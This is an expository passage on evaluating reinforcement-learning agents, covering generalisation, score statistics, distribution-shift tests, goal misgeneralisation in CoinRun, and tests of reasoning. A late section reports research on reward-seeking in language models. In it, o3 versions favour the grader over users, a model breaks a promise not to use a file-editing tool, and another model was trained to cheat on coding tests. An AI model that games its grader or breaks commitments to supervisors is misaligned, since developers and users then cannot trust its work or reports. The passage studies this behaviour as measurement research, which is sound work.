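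Sticky actions usually lower the scores of ordinary learning agents somewhat. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, reports that they did not change the ranking of the two agents it compared, with Rainbow still scoring higher than DQN.

A memorised script can also work under sticky actions if a late button press does little harm in the game. For instance, a character that mostly runs right loses little by running right for one extra step. This may be why the replayed scripts in the Sonic benchmark outscored PPO.

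### Acting well in an unfamiliar level

The best behaviour on an unseen level may differ in kind from the best behaviour in training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the handwriting, and unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

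Ghosh and colleagues tested this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. The agent sees an image and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again on the same image. Their DQN agent learned to give the same answer to the same image every time. This works perfectly on training images. On a new image, the agent either guesses correctly at once or repeats the same wrong answer until time runs out.

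Two variants of the agent matched its performance in training. One guesses at random after a first mistake. The other tries answers in order of confidence, eliminating each one that turns out to be wrong. Neither variant was better at recognising clothes, but both did better than the original agent on new images.

Suppose an agent's evidence gives "coat" a 90% probability and "shirt" 10%, and there is no time limit. An agent that always answers "coat" will be wrong for ever in one case out of ten, so its expected loss is infinite. An agent that guesses "coat" first and switches to "shirt" if that is wrong loses 0.1 points on average. An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses cannot rule out labels it has already tried, but it can randomise. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means "coat" 75% of the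 time and "shirt" 25%. It then loses 0.6 points on average.

The general argument treats the unseen level as partly hidden from the agent, even when everything relevant is on the screen. The training levels are consistent with many accounts of how the game works, and the agent doesn't know which account is true. Ghosh and colleagues model a test episode as a draw from these possibilities, weighted by how plausible each is given the training data. If the weights are right, a policy's expected test return is its average return over the draws:

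$$\text{expected test return of } \pi = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where D is the training data, M is one possible environment and J<sub>M</sub>(π) is the policy's expected return in it. They call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that what it lacks here is knowledge.

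Known results about such problems imply three things about the best policy. It generally needs memory, because early events in the episode are evidence about which environment this is. If the agent has no memory, its best policy may involve choosing some actions at random. The best policy may also take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments, because an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides. Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to learn such actions if it has already memorised its training levels.

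An agent should be decisive where it has good evidence and experiment where it doesn't, so rewarding random behaviour everywhere does not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and merged them into a policy that keeps available any action that at least one of them favours. On unseen levels, the merged policy clearly beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of its untrained starting policy, but the merged policy's score did not. Training four policies without the penalty helped less. The experiment supports the theory, but four policies only very roughly represent all the environments consistent with the training levels.

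The average score over unseen levels still estimates the expected score on new levels from the same source, so the held-out test remains valid. But the best policy for the training levels may be a poor choice for new ones, contrary to the assumption borrowed from supervised learning. The problem fades with enough training levels, because the zookeeper eventually learns to read any map.

### What the agent may learn during the test

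The rules of the test determine whether an agent can benefit from trying things out. In a zero-shot test, as in most work on Procgen, every episode counts from its first step. In the Sonic benchmark, the agent first practises on each test level, so the score also reflects how quickly the algorithm learns. After practice, the level is no longer unseen, so a good final score on it is no evidence that the agent would do well on the next level without practice.

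An agent may also learn within the episode while its network stays frozen. The guesser that works by elimination follows a fixed rule, but its memory of failed guesses changes what it does. Testing such an agent without further training still counts as zero-shot, but the test measures more than the agent's first reaction. How much the agent can learn this way depends on the game. A fatal mistake in CoinRun ends the episode before the agent can use what it just learned, while in RandomMazes the agent can back out of a dead end. Some tests, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, are designed around this kind of learning.

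A test report needs to state how many attempts the agent gets, whether its memory survives from one attempt to the next, and whether early failures count. Extra attempts raise a score even if the agent learns nothing from them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Its average chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts, with no memory between them, was 52.9%. An agent that does better on its fifth attempt has shown learning only if it beats what it would score by retrying without memory.

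### Episodes, levels and training runs

An agent's average score varies by chance for three reasons. Episodes on the same level differ because the game or the policy is random. Levels differ in difficulty, so the average depends on which ones are sampled. Training the same algorithm twice produces two different agents. Collecting more data on one source of variation does not reduce the uncertainty from the other two.

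The n in Hoeffding's formula counts test levels, so 50 levels give a margin of √(ln(40)/100) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percentage points. With 10 levels the margin is 43 percentage points, even if the agent plays 10,000 episodes on them.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error for tests scored as success or failure. Suppose the tester draws M levels independently and plays each N times. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a level, which varies from level to level. Then the variance of the average score is

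$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right).$$

Running more episodes per level shrinks only the second term, while adding more levels shrinks both. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of all levels and 50% on the rest has a true average of 70%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is as follows.

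| Test | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 levels, 1 episode each | 10 | 14.5 points |
| 10 levels, 1,000 episodes each | 10,000 | 6.3 points |
| 50 levels, 1 episode each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 levels, 1 episode each | 10,000 | 0.5 points |

Fifty episodes on 50 levels are about as informative as 10,000 episodes on 10 levels. Repeated episodes on a particular level do show how reliably the agent handles it. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

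Real tasks often differ much more in difficulty than those in this example. DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4% on 500 software problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues found 52.9% and 15.5%. Repeating the same tasks adds least when, as here, the agent can solve some reliably and others hardly ever.

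The last source of chance, the training run, matters when the claim is about an algorithm and not about one finished agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single run "an anecdote". *RE-0* (2026) trained an agent for simulated robot tasks three times with the same data and recipe. On a task called "spill", the agent had succeeded in 34 of 50 test episodes before this training. Afterwards, one run succeeded in all 50 and the other two in 33 each. Anyone who had seen only the best run would have reported a large improvement. On another task, "door", all three runs succeeded in all 50 episodes.

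The number of runs needed rises steeply as the claimed improvement gets smaller. To compare two algorithms with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, the standard formula for the number of runs of each is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain then takes 16 runs of each algorithm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Almost nobody does 99 runs.

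### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Five training runs on each of some 50 Atari games used to take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor, so most researchers did only three to ten runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how reliable conclusions from so few runs are. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small groups of these runs to see how the results varied.

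Papers usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median across games. This median varied so much that reliable comparisons would have needed 50 to 100 runs. In one case, the published medians probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Some papers also reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. CURL, the supposed successor to an older algorithm called DER, was scored in this more generous way. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL.

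"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean for summarising scores across games. The evaluator first rescales each game's scores, for instance so that random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, and pools the scores of all runs on all games. The evaluator then drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Suppose the eight pooled scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 6.6, almost entirely because of the score of 50. The median is 0.4 and depends on only the two middle scores. The interquartile mean averages 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to give 0.475. It resists outliers while using half of the data, so it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

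To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. For each game, they randomly draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the interquartile mean of all the drawn runs and repeat this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their checks, the interval worked well with ten runs per game but was too narrow with three.

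*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* applied these methods to published Procgen results and cast doubt on several claimed advances. It estimated the chance that a new algorithm beats an older one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC's creators had presented it as better than an algorithm called PLR, but its estimated chance of beating PLR was only 40% to 50%. For several other claimed improvements, the chance was 50% to 70%.

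The interquartile mean can hide failures to generalise. If an agent fails completely on a few games, those scores fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores and reporting how far the agent falls short of a target such as human performance, a measure that includes the worst games.

Their methods have become standard, though the number of runs has not risen much. *CIG* (2026), on a method for exploring unfamiliar environments, is typical in reporting interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals from five runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how precision depends on the number of runs by doing 20 in each of eight environments. Averaged over the tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two runs, ±40% with three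 and ±22% with five. The benchmark's main results use ten. Researchers can do more runs when training takes little compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 runs of each variant and pairs runs that start from the same random numbers.

For agents built on language models, the usual practice is weaker. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason and colleagues, 2026) reports that most papers run the agent once per task. In its experiments, an unchanged agent's best and worst overall scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most probable next word, because the computation is not perfectly repeatable. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then went on to different solutions. By the paper's calculation, detecting a 2-point gain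 takes about 9 runs over the 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain takes about 36. These figures are lower than the 99 runs above because they concern repeated tests of a finished agent, not repeated training.

A confidence interval also reflects only the sources of randomness included in its calculation. The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs but keeps the games fixed, so it estimates how the algorithm would do if it were retrained on the same games. To support a claim about new tasks, the evaluator has to resample the tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) resamples its 15 tasks, keeping the five attempts at each task together. Treating the 75 attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower.

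## Tests that change the task after training

An agent may rely on something that is true of every level the training generator makes, such as the coin always being at the end of the level in CoinRun. To test for this, the tester has to build levels that the generator would never make.

### Why a shortcut survives an ordinary test

Suppose a team trains a program to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The program could learn the shapes of the animals, or that green ground means "cow". The rule about the ground is a shortcut, because it scores well but uses a cue that the task is not meant to test. If the team splits the photographs at random, the test set also shows cows on grass and camels on sand, so both rules label every photograph correctly.

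The two rules score differently only on photographs where they give different answers. If these make up a share q of the source's photographs, the shortcut lowers the program's score by at most q. When q is zero, no i.i.d. test of any size can distinguish the rules. If one photograph in a thousand shows a cow on sand, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten of them. The shortcut then lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.4-point margin for a test of that size.

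A hundred photographs of cows on beaches would be much more informative, because a program that classifies by shape would label most of them correctly, while one that classifies by the ground would get almost all of them wrong. But the score on these photographs doesn't estimate the program's error rate on the photographs it normally receives. The team also has to suspect the shortcut before it can think of using beaches to test for it.

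### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training tasks and the source of the test tasks. An out-of-distribution test uses tasks that the training source would never, or almost never, have produced. Kirk and colleagues classify such tests by how the test values relate to the training values, and some of their examples use a block-stacking agent.

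If an agent trains on towers of two, three, five and six blocks, a tower of four tests interpolation, because four is new but within the training range. A tower of ten tests extrapolation, because ten is outside that range. If the agent also built towers only from wooden blocks and walls only from plastic ones during training, a plastic tower tests recombination, because the material and the structure are familiar but the pairing is new.

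The cow on the beach is also a recombination. The program has seen many cows and a lot of sand, so unfamiliarity with either cannot explain a failure. Failures at extrapolation are harder to interpret. An agent that drops the tenth block may have learned a poor rule for stacking, or it may have learned a good one but lack the precision for tall towers. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to make the changed task easier than the original.

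### Atari games made easier

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player who misses it loses the point. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually about level with the ball, so an agent can play well by following either the ball or that paddle.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated the two cues by altering the game's memory during play. They froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The agent could still see the ball, and its opponent was no stronger than before, but DQN's average score fell from 19 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. Of the six learning algorithms they tested, only IMPALA, which uses a larger network than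 most of the others, kept a positive score. The other agents had apparently learned to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

Researchers often inspect a network with importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence its choices, but these maps would have given the wrong impression here. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same software, points out that in Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer might think the agent follows the ball.

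The software, also called HackAtari, has grown from 50 variations on 16 games to more than 224 on 33. Most of the variations simplify the game or change only its appearance. Earlier studies tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score may just reflect the added difficulty. Added difficulty cannot explain a lower score on a version that really is simpler.

To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or who reported technical problems. The paper gives the number of remaining participants as 128 in its description of the method and in its appendix, but as 134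 in its results, without explaining the difference. Either number gives an average of between eight and nine people per game.

The table gives average scores before and after the change for seven of the games.

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
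| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing | Player's figure is red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With the traffic stopped, human participants doubled their score, while DQN did not get any chickens across.

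To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues measure how far each player's score exceeds that of random play, and how much this advantage changes:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(A' - R') - (A - R)}{|A - R|},$$

where A is the player's score and R the score of random play on the original game, and A′ and R′ are the same scores on the changed game. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN's advantage over it fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%. The participants' advantage rose from 5.4 points to 8.4, a change of +55%.

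By this measure, IMPALA held up best of the deep agents but still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. People improved on 13 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player and so may not be a simplification. Their scores fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired or had also learned a route that only worked in the old maze.

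The count of ten depends somewhat on the formula. It includes Bowling as a loss, although IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, because the score of random play rose more, from 63 to 90.

IMPALA also stayed superhuman on average across the variations despite its large losses, partly because it started so far ahead. In Space Invaders, it lost more than a quarter of its score but still scored about five times the 1,669 points that a professional tester had scored on the original game. The average is also an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores, and IMPALA scored zero on several of the changed games.

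The human results also have weaknesses. The participants were beginners, and they always played the changed game last, so some of their improvement may just be practice. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. Even where they improved, they did not necessarily play well, and IMPALA still outscored them on five of the 15 changed games, including Pong and Breakout. But the study is good evidence that most of the changes do not make the games harder for someone who can already play them, which the comparison requires.

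### The moved coin

A score near zero reveals little about what the agent is doing instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun to show this behaviour. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin by the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent could score equally well on ordinary held-out levels whether it had learned to go right or to reach the coin.

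Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills on the changed task but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the same number of levels for the same number of steps collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The coin often lies on the agent's path, so an agent can pick it up by accident. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often this happens, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage may come simply from being better at staying alive.

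Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agent touched the coin somewhat more often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour slightly.

Even after this test, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply going right, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

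PPO also trains a second network output, the critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The agent's actions and the critic's predictions therefore depended on different substitutes for the coin.

More levels of the same kind would not have prevented this, but limited variation in the coin's position helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level.

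Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. After training, the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on the cheese's usual location unless the region was quite large.

A substitute goal can also be something that was useful in training but stops being useful in the test. In another maze game, the agent collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests with them. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part, but the test reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the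 key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

### What a drop in score can mean

The same low score on a changed task can have any of three causes. The agent's skill may no longer work there, the agent may be using its skill to pursue a different goal, or the test may unfairly demand something that the agent's training could not have prepared it for.

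The tester has to record what the agent does, as well as its reward, to tell whether it has lost a skill or is pursuing a different goal. In CoinRun, an agent that falls into a pit has failed to get through the level. One that skips the coin and reaches the far end can still get through the level, but is pursuing a goal other than the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version of this distinction. Let τ be the path that the agent takes. They compare how probable τ would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for a "device", a policy that is not pursuing any goal. The first probability is

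$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where R runs over possible goals and η(R) is the probability assigned to each before seeing the path. The probability for a device is a similar sum over simple policies. If the agent earns little reward but p<sub>agent</sub> is the larger of the two, the definition counts this as goal misgeneralisation.

The method was tested on scripted walkers in a 20-by-20 grid. One walker always took the shortest path to where the goal used to be, and the method put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at 99.99%. Another moved at random until it reached a memorised route, and the method put the probability at about 7%. The calculation requires a list of all the goals worth considering, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

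Results from the game Kangaroo are harder to interpret than those from the coin test. The player is a mother kangaroo who can punch monkeys, collect fruit and rescue her joey. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise fighting over the rescue. Without the monkeys, the agents lose that source of points and score almost nothing. This could reflect a different goal, though one that the original game rewarded well. It could also reflect a lack of skill, if the agents never learned the way to the joey.

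Researchers can check that a changed task is fair by showing that some player can do it. The human participants could do so in most of the Atari games. For the moved coin, agents trained with the coin placed at random in 2% of levels show that the learning algorithm and network can produce an agent that collects the coin. But those agents had information that the original agent lacked. In the original agent's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so no reward ever favoured one over the other. Langosco and colleagues accept that misgeneralisation is then unavoidable if the algorithm happens to be biased towards the unintended rule.

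In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. A person might have chosen either, and nothing in training determined whether colour or shape was the right answer.

Such a result shows which of several equally successful rules the agent learned, but doesn't prove that it learned badly. Whether the result counts against the agent depends on what its developers have claimed about it. The moved-coin test refutes the claim that the agent has learned to collect coins, but not the claim that it can finish ordinary CoinRun levels.

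### Prior knowledge

Another objection to the comparison with people is that they know from experience outside the game that it is safe to cross in front of stationary cars, whereas the agents began with no knowledge of cars and learned everything from pixels and points. The participants may also have been told about the change to Freeway, because an example of the page they read before playing describes all the cars as stopped.

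The human scores are meant only to show that the changed game does not demand more playing skill than the original. If it does not, the collapse in the agent's score means that its policy depended on something the change removed, such as the movement of the opponent's paddle. That conclusion holds wherever the participants got their knowledge. The objection would be decisive if the study were instead comparing how well people and agents learn from the same experience.

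Blüml and colleagues also tested how much it helps to give agents the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size, instead of raw pixels. Recolouring had little effect on these agents. In Boxing, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1 when its figure turned red, but a PPO agent that saw masks of the objects fell only from 94 to 80. In Pong with the frozen opponent, the ordinary agent scored −15 and the agent with masks scored 12.

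Most gameplay changes still greatly reduced these agents' performance. The most robust agents, which were built from decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. A lack of prior knowledge about objects therefore seems to explain many of the failures under recolouring, but only some of the other failures. People also know what cars, ladders and enemies are for, knowledge that the experiment did not give the agents.

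The objection applies more strongly to the paper's title. A footnote defines "intelligence" narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people find easy. Whether such a test measures intelligence in any wider sense is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

### Separating two strategies in a language model

The same problem arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's answers. The model can earn a high score by doing what its users and developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, the two strategies give the same answers.

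In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second strategy reward-seeking and compare it to running right in CoinRun. In one example, picked as an illustration, a user asked for a random odd number. The model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

The remedy for the coin was to vary its position in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains why varying the tasks may not work for reward-seeking. The reward in any training task is whatever the grader gives, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well however varied the tasks are, and the training reward does not discourage reward-seeking.

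To separate the strategies, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader. They continue its training on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. Stating the new belief in the prompt is less reliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test. The documents describe what the grader and another party prefer, but never show a model acting on those preferences, since the model being trained might simply imitate it.

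They train two copies of the model. For one copy, the documents present the grader as preferring list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users as preferring ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use feature f, here list comprehensions, the measure is

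$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) - R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f).$$

If the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of its solutions and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both would have a gap of about zero.

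The parties must conflict for the test to show whom the model is trying to please. In early experiments the researchers instilled a preference for one party only, and the results did not show this. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It used comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

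To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly showed whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please the user, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a version from another organisation, Redwood Research, whose training had led it to cheat on coding tests. On short tasks, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

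They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, which suggests that the later versions were not simply better at absorbing the documents.

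Another experiment used the method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
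|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version of the model had been tested only with the belief that the grader rewards honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. They also had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable. A gap near zero in a new model would therefore be hard to interpret, because the model might not be reward-seeking or the documents might not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour.

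## Why a high score does not by itself show reasoning

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin and the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle scored well using rules that nobody had intended. Researchers discovered this by guessing the rule and building a task on which it would fail. Showing that an agent reasons requires the same kind of work, as well as a testable definition of reasoning.

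### A working definition

For testing purposes, an agent reasons when it derives a conclusion or a plan from facts and relations it represents. Its behaviour should stay the same when only surface details change, but should change when the relations do.

If Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl, a program can correctly name the tallest person without comparing heights, by always answering with the first name. It will still be right if the names are changed, but wrong if both comparisons use "shorter" instead of "taller", because the tallest person is then named last. Someone who works out the answer will be right in every version.

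An agent can ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones without reasoning. For example, a maze agent that follows the right-hand wall ignores the colour of the walls and takes a different path when they move, yet it never represents the maze. A tester can detect this by checking whether the agent uses information about a part of the maze before reaching it. If the agent sees a distant passage close, a wall-follower will still walk up to the blockage and back, while an agent that uses what it saw will avoid the passage.

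Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, separates planning, which includes anticipating the consequences of actions, from quantitative and logical reasoning, which means inferring new information from the quantities or logical relations in a task. The working definition of reasoning covers both. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, follows a theory from psychology that treats reasoning as a pattern of performance across tasks such as continuing number sequences, judging syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. In this theory, no single task defines reasoning, and reasoning is expected to be linked to other abilities such as working memory.

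According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, animal psychologists often define complex cognition as whatever simple conditioning and inborn action patterns cannot easily explain. The drawback is that an animal can stop counting as having complex cognition whenever somebody thinks of a new simple explanation for its behaviour.

### From score to process

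The argument against inferring reasoning directly from a score has four steps:

1. A score counts successes.
2. Different processes can produce the same successes.
3. If those processes agree on everything the training source produces, test items from that source cannot separate them.
4. A claim about the process therefore needs a test on which the candidate processes would behave differently.

An experiment with fish shows that different processes can succeed equally well. In 1999 Hughes and Blight reported on fish that had learned to collect food from a maze with eight arms. With landmarks, the fish seemed to remember which arms they had visited. Without landmarks, they used fixed routines, such as visiting every third arm, which also reaches all eight without a repeat. The experimenters distinguished the two methods by closing the arms for a while mid-trial, after which only the fish without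 landmarks did worse.

A test from the training source can sometimes expose a shortcut, although *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) calls it impossible for any such test to tell real problem-solving from shortcuts. For example, a maze generator that often builds loops would expose an agent that only follows walls.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the last step precise. For two candidate processes,

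$$\frac{P(\text{reasoning}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{shortcut})}.$$

If reasoning and the shortcut are equally likely to produce the observed score, the score does not change the odds between them, however long the test. Suppose the tester then writes ten changed items on which a reasoner would succeed 90% of the time and the shortcut 10%, independently for each item. If an agent gets nine of them right, the odds in favour of reasoning over the shortcut increase by a factor of 9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 million. But this compares reasoning only with the shortcut the tester had in mind. The result would equally favour another shortcut that also had a 90% chance of success on each changed item.

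The best-known example of such a test involved Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story as a lesson for AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans could answer with his trainer away, which seemed to rule out signals from the trainer, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with the questioner's face hidden. Hans failed both tests, which a horse that could do arithmetic would have passed. He had been stopping his taps when he saw small changes in people's faces.

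### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would defeat every test of this kind. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. The machine's programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

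The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His games look brilliant but are evidence only of the grandmasters' ability.

Block's machine would also pass any test based on the two behavioural signs of reasoning. If a tester renames the people in the height puzzle or reverses a relation, the right reply is already on the tape. The tester would have to examine the machine's internal workings to distinguish it from an agent that reasons. The working definition therefore has to include what the agent represents as well as how it behaves.

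Block accepts that a being can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who process information quite differently from us, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. His argument rules out only one kind of process as a basis for intelligence.

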